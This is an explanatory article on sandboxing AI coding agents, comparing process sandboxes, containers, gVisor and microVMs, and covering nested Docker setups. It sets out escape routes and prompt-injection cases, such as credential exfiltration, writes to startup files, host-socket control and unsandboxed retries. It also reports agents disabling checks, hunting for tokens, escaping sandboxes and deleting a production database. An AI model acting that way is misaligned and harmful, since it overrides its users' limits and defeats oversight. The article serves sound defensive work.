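# Sandboxing AI coding and browser agents: nested sandboxes, container escape and host-socket exposure

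## What is an AI agent's sandbox, and what is it meant to stop?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that read and edit files, run commands in a terminal or control a web browser. The model only produces text, and a surrounding program, usually called the harness, turns some of that text into actions on a computer. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent in the code editor Cursor can work this way for hours, changing a project, running its tests and trying again when they fail. Unless something restricts it, an agent acts with the permissions of the person who started it, as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out, so it can open any file that person can open.

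A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and credentials the code inside it can reach. The host is the machine and operating system on which the sandbox runs. An escape happens when code inside gains access that the sandbox was supposed to deny. Sandboxes are much older than AI agents. Apple introduced Seatbelt, the macOS mechanism that the Chrome browser and several coding agents now use, in 2007. Agents are unusual in that the person who starts the work does not know which commands will run, because the model writes them during the task.

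### One request, from sentence to output

Suppose a developer types "the date test is failing, please fix it". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what Codex does next, and other coding agents work in much the same way.

The harness first assembles a prompt from the developer's sentence, descriptions of the available tools, the current directory and, in Codex, a description of the sandbox (which folders are writable, whether there is network access, and when to ask for permission). It sends the prompt to the model, typically on the vendor's servers. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Here the tool call names the shell tool and the command that runs the project's tests, but the command has not yet run on the developer's machine.

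The harness may then compare the command with a list of rules, ask the developer, or simply proceed. If it proceeds, it starts the command as a new program. The tests run and print an error. The harness appends that output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which proposes an edit and then another test run. This cycle, called the agent loop, ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. A single request can involve hundreds of calls before that.

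A sandbox restricts a command and everything it starts while they run. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation, version-control tools, package managers and test runners all inherit the same limits. This works better than filtering the text of commands. In *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think*, Alderson gives the example of an agent that may only edit project files and run tests. It could write a test that deletes the user's home directory, then run it without breaking those rules. A filter on command text would allow the command as a routine test run, but a sandbox blocks the deletion.

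However, the sandbox often covers only part of what an agent runs. According to Bolin, Codex applies its sandbox only to its own shell tool and leaves tools from MCP servers (add-on programs that connect an agent to outside services) to enforce their own limits. Claude Code's built-in sandbox also covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, file tools, web tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) run outside it. Anthropic recommends running the entire Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine to keep them all within one boundary.

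### The operating-system terms

A running program is called a process. It has its own memory, but to read a disk or send data over a network, it must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls the hardware and grants or denies each request. Most sandboxes work by adding rules that make the kernel deny more requests.

The kernel normally grants or refuses a process's requests based on which user the process belongs to. It skips most permission checks for root, the administrator account. Linux divides root's power into about forty capabilities, such as the power to reconfigure the network, so that a process can hold one without the others. (These are unrelated to the "capabilities" of AI models.) A Linux namespace changes what a process can see. Inside its own namespaces, a process may have a different directory tree or no network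 connection, and it may count as root there while remaining an ordinary user on the host. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files and the network through namespaces. It still shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can expose the host to every container on it.

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs a second operating system with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor runs virtual machines and divides the real hardware among them. Code that takes control of the kernel inside a virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host, so people generally regard a virtual machine as the stronger boundary.

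A Unix socket is a connection point between processes on the same machine, and it usually appears as a file. A process that can open the socket can exchange data with whatever program is listening at the other end, even if the process's network connection is cut. A proxy relays network traffic for another program and can block it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the only route to the internet from inside Claude Code's sandbox is a Unix socket that leads to a proxy outside, which checks each destination against the approved domains.

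### Four sources of harm

The most obvious danger is that an agent makes a mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 130 of them, the model had chosen a wrong action. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", the usual shorthand for the home directory, and deleted the home directory. Another agent, in a case summarised in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, was rebuilding a test environment when it mistook links to other folders for the folders themselves. It followed them into live working files and deleted about 48,000 in under two minutes. A sandbox that allowed writes only inside the test environment would have prevented this, provided it checked where each link led.

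Prompt injection is text in a file or web page that an agent treats as instructions. It is possible because the agent loop puts every tool's output into the same prompt as the user's request. Attackers can plant such text in a code repository, a proposed code change or one of the instruction files that agents read at startup. Only 21 of the 290 reports involved injection, but this probably understates how common it is, because people can only report what they notice. They notice a missing directory at once, whereas the incidents that Zhong and colleagues found had gone unnoticed by the victim were typically credential thefts. Public reports can't establish how often either kind of incident happens.

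Models have become much harder to hijack in this way. In July 2026 a third party, Trajectory Labs, made 720 injection attempts against recent Claude models with Anthropic's automatic action review switched on. None succeeded, although the attacks had been tuned against an older model. But Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which an internal tester tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had nothing anomalous to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing traffic would have stopped the attack.

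The third source is a malicious software package, which can do harm even if the model makes no mistake. Many packages run their own scripts when a developer installs or builds them. Zhong and colleagues describe a build in which a malicious dependency reads the user's SSH key (a secret file that gives access to other machines) and changes the user's terminal configuration. The agent has run the ordinary build command, as the developer would have, and neither can tell afterwards what the script did.

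Finally, an agent may look for a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from an internal incident log. After a login error, one agent began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another retried a deployment with a pre-deployment check switched off after the check failed. Anthropic has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and some of the 2026 incidents in which models left their test environments were of this kind. Users want the persistence behind this behavior. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents doing more than they had asked for without crossing any permission boundary, and the study notes that agents are designed to try another path after a refusal. This is useful if the other path avoids sensitive data, but not if the user objected to the whole idea.

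This last source demands the most from a sandbox, because a persistent agent may try many ways around the boundary, whereas a clumsy one runs into it by accident. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes nobody thought to forbid.

### Files, network and credentials

A sandbox has to guard three things, and the malicious build script shows why the first two depend on each other.

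Suppose the sandbox confines the script to the project directory but leaves the network open. The script can no longer read the SSH key, but it can still read the project, as any build must, and send what it finds to the attacker. Project directories often hold private source code and a file of passwords for test services. Many sandboxes are looser and restrict only writing, so the script can read and send the SSH key too.

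Now suppose instead that the network is closed and the files are open. The script can read the key but can't send it anywhere, so it adds a line to the file that the developer's terminal runs at startup. The next time the developer opens a terminal, that line runs outside the sandbox with full network access and sends the key out. In its documentation for the setting that turns off file isolation, Anthropic warns that a command can widen its access on the next run by writing startup files, programs or Claude Code's own settings.

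Credentials need separate protection because an agent can use a valid credential through channels the sandbox permits. On April 24, 2026, an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had run into a credentials problem while working in a staging environment, a copy meant for testing. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, it used an access token that was intended for a limited function but carried broad permissions. The backups were on the same storage volume and were deleted too.

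File isolation would not have protected a database on someone else's servers. Network isolation would have helped only if it had blocked Railway, which an agent working with that service may well need to reach. Giving the agent a token that could not delete data, or keeping the token out of its reach, would have been effective. Claude Code's web version keeps the real token for code repositories outside the sandbox. The sandbox holds only a restricted credential, which it sends to an outside proxy. The proxy checks what the agent is trying to do and attaches the real token. OpenAI (2026) also manages files, network access and credentials separately for its own staff's use of Codex. It limits which folders Codex can write to, lists permitted and blocked domains, and keeps login credentials in the operating system's protected store.

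### Why permission prompts gave way to sandboxes

Claude Code launched with a simpler defence, which let it read files freely but made it ask the user before writing files, running most commands or using the network. Anthropic reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks, with people paying less attention to each request as they saw more of them. Users approved about 93% of requests. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, makes the same argument for Cursor and adds that the fatigue gets worse when an engineer runs several agents at once.

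Most permission requests are harmless, so a 93% approval rate proves little by itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) provides better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. They were not working on their own code and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic ran the study to support a product decision. But the decline within sessions fits the independent research that *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reviews, which found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time and do not necessarily understand the requests they see.

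A prompt to approve a build or setup script shows the command but not its effects, so even a careful reader would have approved the malicious build above.

Vendors therefore set a boundary in advance and let the agent work freely inside it. In OpenAI's terms, the sandbox sets the technical limits, and the approval policy determines when the agent must ask before crossing them. Codex and, now, the code editor Zed apply a sandbox by default, while Claude Code users have to switch it on. On most plans, Anthropic has made it the default for a second model to review actions in the user's place. This model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, but in an earlier evaluation it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic describes it as a layer to use inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

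The best-known figure in favour of sandboxes comes from Anthropic, which reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often. Both figures measure interruptions rather than security. A prompt disappears whenever a command runs inside the boundary, whether or not the boundary would stop anything harmful, and switching off all prompts without using a sandbox would cut them by 100%. A measure of security would have to count the harmful actions agents attempted and the share that succeeded, with and without the sandbox.

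*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that automatic approval inside a sandbox limits the damage only when the sandbox is correctly configured. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a missing component prevents the sandbox from starting. Sandboxes also block legitimate work, and many harnesses then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off entirely.

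## How are sandboxes for agents built?

The main choice in building an agent sandbox is how much of the host the agent's commands will share. Builders can use a process sandbox, which runs a command as an ordinary process and has the host's kernel block some of its requests, or they can put the command in a container. They can also place a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the command and the host, or give the command a virtual machine. A design that shares less with the host usually takes more time and computing resources to start and run. On developers' own machines, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor use process sandboxes, which start quickly and let the agent use the tools already installed there.

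### Process sandboxes on Linux

A process sandbox runs a command on the real machine, under the user's account, with restrictions that the command cannot lift. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex build theirs from bubblewrap and seccomp.

Bubblewrap is a small program that controls which parts of the system are visible to a command. It creates new kernel namespaces and builds a directory tree from parts of the real one. It mounts some folders as writable and others as read-only, can leave folders out, and then runs the command inside that tree. Bubblewrap needs no administrator rights, because Linux can let an ordinary user's process create these namespaces.

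Seccomp is a kernel feature that filters system calls. A process gives the kernel a short filter, and the kernel then applies it to every system call from that process and its children. The process cannot remove the filter. A seccomp filter can identify which call a process is making but, as Haugland notes, has no easy access to the path of the file involved. It can therefore block a whole type of request, such as opening Unix sockets, but another mechanism has to protect particular folders.

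Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap for this. Cursor's engineers wanted to hide the files that users list in a .cursorignore file, but no existing open-source tool supported this, so they combined seccomp with Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process give up access to parts of the file system. Cursor runs each command on a layered copy of the workspace, with locked substitutes in place of the ignored files. Haugland reports that finding and replacing those files is the slowest part of the Linux sandbox.

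A process sandbox shares the kernel, the user account and usually most of the files with the host. Code could escape by exploiting a kernel flaw, or without one if the sandbox's rules leave a useful path open. The sandbox adds little overhead because there is no image to download or second system to boot. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* calls the overhead "minimal", with some file operations slightly slower, but gives no measurements.

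Bubblewrap also carries a risk because it relies on namespaces that let ordinary programs reach parts of the kernel that only root could otherwise use. Ubuntu 24.04 and later restrict these namespaces by default. Anthropic tells users to exempt bubblewrap alone. OpenAI gives Codex users a setting that lifts the restriction for the whole machine. This lets the agent's sandbox start, but it also lets every other program reach those parts of the kernel again. Anthropic's narrower exemption seems clearly better.

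### Seatbelt on macOS

Unlike bubblewrap, Seatbelt leaves the directory tree as it is. When a process attempts an operation, Seatbelt checks it against a profile, which is a list of rules that can cover files, network connections and other behavior. Apple deprecated Seatbelt's command-line tool in 2016 but has not removed it.

Cursor's team considered three alternatives. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, and programs the agent had written or altered could then have inherited Cursor's trusted status. Containers would have limited agents to Linux programs. Virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory, although Haugland does not say how much.

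A sandbox that checks each operation as it happens can protect files that appear during a session. Anthropic's sandbox runtime is a separate program that can wrap all of Claude Code. According to Anthropic, on macOS the runtime also protects sensitive files in repositories that the agent creates or downloads during the session. On Linux, it lists the protected files once, at launch, so it misses any that the session creates later.

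Every Seatbelt profile also needs a default for operations that no rule mentions. A default-deny profile refuses them, so it has to list everything a command may do, and a missing rule shows up when a build breaks. A default-allow profile permits them, which means that failing to prohibit a dangerous operation leaves an opening that may go unnoticed. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes an escape from the default-allow profile of Antigravity, Google's coding agent.

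A sandbox profile that denies access by default can still grant a lot of it. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes the standard macOS profile of Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, as default-deny, but the profile explicitly allows broad file reads and unrestricted network access.

### One test run inside Claude Code's sandbox

Suppose the developer with the failing date test uses Claude Code on Linux with the sandbox on, and lets sandboxed commands run without approval. When the model issues a command to run the tests, Claude Code first checks whether any rule forbids it. If none does, Claude Code starts the command inside the sandbox.

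Bubblewrap controls which files the test program can read and write. Anthropic's default settings let sandboxed commands read almost every file on the computer, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, unless the user has blocked them. The tests can write to the project, a temporary folder and any folder the user has added. Even inside the project, some files stay read-only, including Claude Code's own settings, the terminal's startup files and Git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. If one of these files doesn't exist yet, the sandbox puts an empty read-only placeholder in its place so that the command can't create it.

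The tests also inherit Claude Code's environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. These often include access tokens. The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to remove, so the user has to name the ones to remove. The user can instead mask a credential, so that the command receives only a placeholder and the proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real value on requests to approved sites. This requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, which it doesn't do by default.

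The command gets its own network namespace, with no connection to the outside. Inside it, "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself, reaches only that command. The tests can start a small server and talk to it, but they can't connect directly to a database running elsewhere on the developer's machine.

When a test downloads a file, environment variables set by Claude Code direct the request to a proxy on the host. A relay program called socat carries it there through a Unix socket. The proxy filters connections by domain name, and its list of allowed domains is initially empty. It holds a connection to an unfamiliar site until the user or an automatic reviewer decides whether to allow it. It also refuses most names that resolve to the developer's own machine or to a cloud metadata service, where code can often obtain credentials.

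The proxy is the command's only route to the network, so programs that ignore the proxy settings, including plain SSH and most database drivers, can't connect even to approved sites. An optional seccomp filter stops the command from opening Unix sockets of its own, which might let it connect to other programs on the host.

The tests fail again and exit. The namespaces disappear when their last process exits, Claude Code removes the placeholders, and the error message goes back to the model. If the sandbox caused the failure, the model may request to rerun the command outside it. The user's settings determine who approves that request. A standing rule that allows the command also approves the unsandboxed retry without a prompt, which may surprise a user who wrote the rule for convenience. Users and administrators can turn off these retries.

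### Containers, user-space kernels and microVMs

A container uses the same kind of namespaces as bubblewrap but normally starts from an image, which packages its own programs, libraries and other files. The host's files appear inside only if someone mounts them, or attaches them to the container's directory tree. In its container mode, Gemini CLI mounts the project folder at the same path as on the host. The developer's SSH key is therefore absent unless someone mounts it too, whereas Claude Code's default process sandbox leaves it readable.

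An escape from a container could exploit a flaw in the shared kernel, a careless mount, or a bug in the software that sets the container up. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) gives the example of a 2024 bug in runc, a program that starts containers. The bug left a reference to a host directory open to the code inside the container. Google says containers add minimal overhead after the first build.

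gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host's kernel. It is a user-space kernel, a program that answers a sandbox's system calls so that few reach the host's kernel. When the date test opens a file, gVisor intercepts the request and handles it in its own kernel, which Google wrote in Go, a language that rules out many of the memory errors common in C. gVisor makes a limited set of system calls to the host when it needs something from it. Code that wants to escape would normally have to take control of gVisor first, then find a flaw in the host's kernel that it can reach through those few calls.

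gVisor adds work to each system call it intercepts. A build that opens thousands of small files therefore slows down more than a long calculation, which makes few system calls. Google calls gVisor the strongest isolation available for Gemini CLI, but it runs only on Linux, and Gemini CLI never selects it automatically.

Firecracker, which Amazon developed, runs microVMs, which are small virtual machines that start quickly. It saves time by emulating only a few devices, while a conventional virtual machine emulates many. This also leaves less code for an attacker to probe. Code that takes over the microVM's kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in one of the emulated devices to reach the host.

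Each microVM must boot a kernel and reserve memory for it. Cursor rejected virtual machines for commands on a Mac, where a developer may be waiting for each result, but a cloud service can start a virtual machine once and use it for a whole session. Anthropic runs each cloud session of Claude Code in its own virtual machine, and Cursor gives each cloud agent a dedicated machine. Docker Sandboxes runs microVMs on developers' own computers.

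Virtual machines are usually considered the strongest boundary, including by Anthropic. This is plausible because more separate barriers have to fail, but it is based on reasoning about the designs. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of running agents' actions and found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare them with the alternatives on a shared benchmark. A stronger boundary also doesn't restrict access that the user has granted, so a microVM with an open network can leak source code as easily as a container can.

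### Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI compared

A sandbox's default settings often matter more than the sandboxing mechanism. The malicious build script from the previous section, which reads the developer's SSH key and tries to send it to an attacker, shows how much the defaults differ.

Commands run by Codex have no network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. If a user turns access on, it is unrestricted unless the user also enables a separate feature that limits it to approved destinations.

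In Cursor, the script could read the key but could connect only to a limited set of sites. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes the network as blocked by default, but the standard mode allows a built-in list of 98 entries, mostly for package managers and programming languages. The list includes github.com and google.com, and Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains such as github.com can give code a way to send data out. Claude Code starts with no allowed domains, which leads to more interruptions.

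Cursor's default also lets commands read files outside the workspace. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* specifies that the SSH folder is always readable under that setting. On October 1, 2026, Cursor added a stricter mode that limits commands to the workspace, approved paths and the system files that common tools need. In that mode, the list of known servers is the only file in the SSH folder that commands can read, and the script would fail before it reached the network.

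Gemini CLI runs in a sandbox only if the user chooses one. The default profile on macOS would let a script read a secret key and send it anywhere. Google provides five other profiles, which combine three levels of file restriction with either an open network or a proxy. Only the "strict" profiles restrict reading as well as writing.

The products also protect different parts of Git's folder. Codex makes the entire folder read-only, so an agent can't commit without going outside the sandbox. Claude Code and Cursor protect the hooks and the main configuration file but leave most of the folder writable, so their agents can commit freely, but more of Git's files are open to tampering.

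When a command needs more access, Gemini CLI can request the specific folder or network connection and grant it for that run, leaving the other limits in place. Claude Code can also add individual sites and folders, but when it retries a command, it runs the whole command outside the sandbox, as Cursor does. Cursor's recommended mode sends such a retry to a classifier, a small model that decides whether to allow it. The narrower grant is safer because a command that needs only one more folder doesn't also gain network access.

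### Gaps in coverage

Blocking Claude Code's sandboxed commands from reading the SSH folder does not block the built-in file-reading tool, which follows separate permission rules. Likewise, the sandbox's list of allowed domains does not limit the built-in tool for fetching web pages. Several helper programs, including the one that produces Claude Code's status line, run with the developer's full access.

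Cursor also applies its sandbox only to shell commands. Calls to MCP servers and its Fetch tool go to the classifier unless the user has already allowed them. Cursor acknowledges that the classifier can allow calls it should block and block calls it should allow. Zed covers its terminal and fetch tools but does not currently run other tools inside the operating-system sandbox.

Users can also weaken the sandbox themselves. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so developers who need it usually add it to a list of commands that run outside. Anthropic warns that this can give Claude more access than it appears to. If an excluded program is a script Claude can change, or takes its instructions from a file in the project, Claude can edit that script or file to control what runs outside the sandbox.

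The harness can have flaws too. Rashidi describes two in Claude Code, both since patched. Before the user had agreed to trust a project, one could run the project's code and the other let a malicious repository extract data, including Anthropic API keys. A sandbox that starts with the agent's first shell command would not stop either. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, researchers demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules required attacks to cross a security boundary during ordinary use and excluded those that only manipulated the model.

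Anthropic recommends putting all of Claude Code behind one boundary. Doing so closes many of these gaps, but the harness still has to reach the model and save its own settings. Anthropic notes that a session with write access to Claude Code's configuration folders can plant a hook there, which runs without a sandbox at the next ordinary launch. Users of the sandbox runtime have to block writes to those files separately. No form of isolation changes what the harness sends to the model's provider, which includes every file Claude reads.

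### When the sandbox does not start

A security control fails open if a fault leaves everything permitted, and fails closed if a fault stops the work. Claude Code's sandbox fails open by default when a component is missing or the platform is unsupported, as native Windows is. The failIfUnavailable setting makes Claude Code exit at startup instead. An organization that relies on the sandbox needs that setting, and also needs to turn off unsandboxed retries, which let commands run outside the sandbox even when it is working.

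Codex uses a bundled helper if bubblewrap is missing and warns the user at startup if the helper can't create the namespaces it needs. According to Cursor's *Terminal*, Cursor asks for approval before running commands if the Linux kernel lacks the required features. This brings back approval fatigue but at least shows the user that something has changed. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a stricter configuration for the company's own staff, which permits only the read-only and workspace-writing modes, so employees can't select full access.

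Partial failures are harder to notice. If the optional seccomp filter is missing, Claude Code's sandbox still starts on Linux but doesn't block Unix sockets. Under WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, one of those sockets can start programs on the Windows host. Masking can fail in a similar way when a user gives a pattern to mark the secret part of a credential file. If the pattern matches nothing, the real file stays readable by default.

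GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports that Anthropic's runtime did not properly enforce its network limits when the policy listed no allowed domains. Someone who chose the strictest possible policy could therefore have had an open network. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16.

The settings would have looked correct in that case, so the only reliable check is to have the agent try something forbidden and see whether the sandbox blocks it. Anthropic recommends this test. The agent has to run it, because commands the user types into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox.

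### What survives a session

Agent sandboxes on developers' machines are only partly disposable. A process sandbox creates namespaces for one command and discards them when it ends, but the command's changes to the developer's real files remain. Files in the temporary folders also remain. Cursor's stricter reading mode, for example, keeps a private temporary folder for each project and preserves its contents between commands.

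Some sandboxes leave changes behind after a session ends. If a Claude Code session ends abruptly, the empty placeholders can remain in the project and prevent later sessions from saving settings. Gemini CLI's native Windows sandbox marks files with a low integrity level, which restricts how Windows treats them, and the files keep that level after the session. Claude Code also continues to allow access to a website in future sessions if the user answers "don't ask again" for that site.

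Deleting a container removes changes to its own files, but not changes to folders mounted from the host. OpenAI's example container for Codex keeps the project, the command history and Codex's configuration in storage that outlasts the container, so something harmful in those files could still be there when the next container starts.

Cloud sandboxes are usually closer to being disposable because they start from a copy of the project. In Codex's cloud service, setup scripts can use the network and the user's secrets to install what the project needs. Before the agent starts, OpenAI removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off internet access. Removing a secret protects it only if the setup scripts have not copied it into a file that the agent can read.

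A snapshot saves the state of a sandbox so that a later step can return to it. Copying everything would be slow, so DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. According to Rashidi, this cuts saving and restoring to single-digit milliseconds each, fast enough to take a snapshot before every risky step. Another design groups an agent's actions into units that either complete or are fully undone. It undid every failed unit in its creators' tests, but independent tests would be more convincing.

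A snapshot can restore only what is inside it, so it would not have brought back the PocketOS production database, which was on another company's servers. It also can't take back a password the agent has already sent. Anthropic therefore advises users to review every writable folder after an unattended run and, on Linux, anything else the session created. For code changes, OpenAI suggests starting from a separate Git branch with no unsaved work, so the agent's edits are easy to see and reverse.

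### The four constructions side by side

| Construction | Shared with the host | What an escape has to defeat | Cost | Where coding agents use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp on Linux; Seatbelt on macOS) | Kernel, user account and, by default, most readable files | A gap in the rules, or the kernel that enforces them | Nothing to boot; slight slowdown of some file operations | Claude Code, Codex, Cursor; Gemini CLI on macOS |
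| Ordinary container | Kernel and any mounted folders | The container's configuration, the software that starts it, or the host's kernel | An image to download or build; little overhead afterwards | Optional in Gemini CLI; development containers for Claude Code and Codex |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | Host kernel, through a limited set of calls, and any mounted folders | gVisor's kernel, then usually the host's kernel | Extra work on each intercepted system call | Optional in Gemini CLI, on Linux only |
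| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Physical hardware, hypervisor and any shared folders | The hypervisor or an imitated device, usually after the microVM's own kernel | A kernel to boot and memory to reserve for each machine | An option for running all of Claude Code; Docker Sandboxes also use microVMs |

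## What happens when one sandbox has to run inside another?

Suppose the developer with the failing date test now runs the whole coding agent in a container. The tests need a real database, which the project starts in a separate container, so the agent has to build and run containers from inside its own. A sandbox that runs inside another is called a nested sandbox. Nested sandboxes are awkward to build because setting up a sandbox requires privileges that the outer sandbox normally blocks.

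Docker is the best-known software for building and running containers. The command a developer types only sends a request to a daemon, a background service that often has more privilege than whoever makes the request. The daemon then creates the namespaces, mounts the files and starts the container. An ordinary container has no Docker daemon inside it, so an agent running there needs access to one to start containers of its own.

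### Ways to give the agent Docker

The traditional answer is Docker-in-Docker, running a second daemon inside the agent's container. The inner daemon has to mount file systems and configure networks. Docker's default restrictions forbid both, so the outer container has to run in privileged mode, as it did when Docker first announced this capability. According to GitLab's *Security for self-managed runners*, a privileged container has all of root's capabilities on its host, and a job inside it could gain full root access to that machine. GitLab considers the container's security mechanisms effectively disabled and advises using privileged mode only on isolated, short-lived virtual machines, which then isolate the job in place of the container.

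Another option is to share the host's daemon by mounting its host socket, a local connection point through which processes can send the daemon commands. This doesn't require privileged mode, and the agent can reuse images the developer has already downloaded. But the daemon normally runs as root and will accept a command to start a container with the host's entire disk mounted, so an agent with access to the socket effectively controls the host.

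A rootless runtime runs the daemon as an ordinary user. Inside a user namespace, that user acts as root and can mount volumes and set up container networks. Someone who takes over the daemon gets only that user's account. Kubernetes (2026), a project for running containers across many machines, suggests giving an AI coding agent its own local user account and a rootless test cluster.

Rootless Docker is less helpful inside an ordinary Docker container. Docker's *Tips* explains that the outer container still needs privileged mode, which turns off its seccomp filter, its AppArmor profile (another set of kernel-enforced limits) and the masks over sensitive system files. Because the inner daemon runs without root, an attacker needs an extra step, but the outer container does little to stop them after that.

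Sysbox and gVisor replace the program that normally starts containers, and both can run Docker inside a container without privileged mode. Sysbox maps root inside the container to an unprivileged user on the host and doesn't need the host socket, but its containers still share the host's kernel. gVisor can run a complete Docker daemon on its own user-space kernel, where the daemon's root capabilities give it no rights on the host. Docker isn't fully compatible with gVisor, so users have to set up part of the network themselves, and Docker 28 and later need a setting that lets sandboxed code craft arbitrary network packets.

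The remaining choice is to put the agent and a private Docker daemon together in a microVM. The daemon can have every capability it needs, because those capabilities apply to the microVM's kernel. This takes more memory, disk space and startup time, but requires no extra privileges on the host.

### Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for running coding agents, started with containers and later switched to microVMs. Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* (2025) describes an experimental version that ran agents as containers inside the virtual machine that Docker Desktop uses. An agent that escaped its container would still have been inside that virtual machine, but it would have shared it with the developer's other containers. Docker already planned to move to dedicated microVMs, partly so that agents could run containers more securely. Docker (2026) announced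 the change on January 30, explaining that containers look like the obvious answer "until the agent needs to run Docker itself".

Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) rejects conventional virtual machines because they start slowly and use a lot of resources, which pushes developers to skip isolation. It also rejects lightweight isolates, like those that separate JavaScript programs in a browser engine, because they can't install system packages or run arbitrary shell commands. Firecracker has no native support for macOS or Windows, so Docker wrote its own software to run microVMs on those systems and on Linux. The product is now a standalone tool, and Docker has deprecated the version built into Docker Desktop.

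When the agent requests the test database, the request goes to a Docker daemon inside the microVM, not to the host's daemon. The daemon inside the microVM downloads the image and starts the database beside the agent. The agent can become root inside the microVM at any time, and Docker's *Isolation layers* specifies that the security boundary is the hypervisor, not the separation between users inside the microVM. Deleting the sandbox deletes every image and container the agent made there.

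Docker's *Architecture* acknowledges that this uses more resources. Each sandbox has its own virtual machine, daemon and image cache, so sandboxes cannot share downloaded images. Docker describes startup as fast but gives no figure. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) reports one test in which the same website build took about 105 seconds on the host and 89 seconds in a sandbox, and attributes the difference to noise. One pair of runs is weak evidence, but it suggests that the build itself loses little speed in a sandbox. The test did not measure how long the microVM takes to start.

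Docker's April 2026 announcement promised "no path back to the host", but its documentation describes several.

The most important of these is the workspace. By default, Docker mounts the current project directly, so the agent edits the developer's real files. If a project file is a hard link, meaning a second name for a file that also exists outside the project, the agent can change that outside file too, because Docker checks only the path inside the workspace. Docker's clone mode prevents these writes by mounting the repository read-only and giving the agent a private copy to work on. The agent can still read everything in the repository, including password files that Git ignores.

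Docker also forwards the developer's SSH agent by default, a helper program, unrelated to AI agents, that uses the developer's SSH keys to sign in to other machines. The keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can use them through the helper. Turning off forwarding prevents this. MCP servers that Docker's gateway launches locally are another exception to the sandbox boundary, because they run on the host. If one of them starts a container, it uses the host's Docker daemon, so an agent might influence that daemon indirectly through the server's tools. A user who wants the full boundary should avoid registering such servers.

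The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* describes the product as one option under trial and still calls for engineers to review an agent's changes before merging them.

### Why inner sandboxes often start weakened

Claude Code users may want a nested sandbox even if they never run Docker. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* suggests running the built-in command sandbox inside a container or virtual machine, so that each command has tighter limits than the agent as a whole. But bubblewrap, which the command sandbox uses, fails to start in an unprivileged container.

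The problem is /proc, a directory of virtual files through which the Linux kernel exposes running processes and some of its own settings. Container software normally masks the sensitive parts. Bubblewrap tries to mount a fresh /proc that shows only the processes inside the new sandbox, but this copy would lack the masks. To protect the outer sandbox, the kernel blocks unprivileged processes from mounting a fresh /proc when the existing one is partly hidden, so Bubblewrap's mount fails and the inner sandbox breaks.

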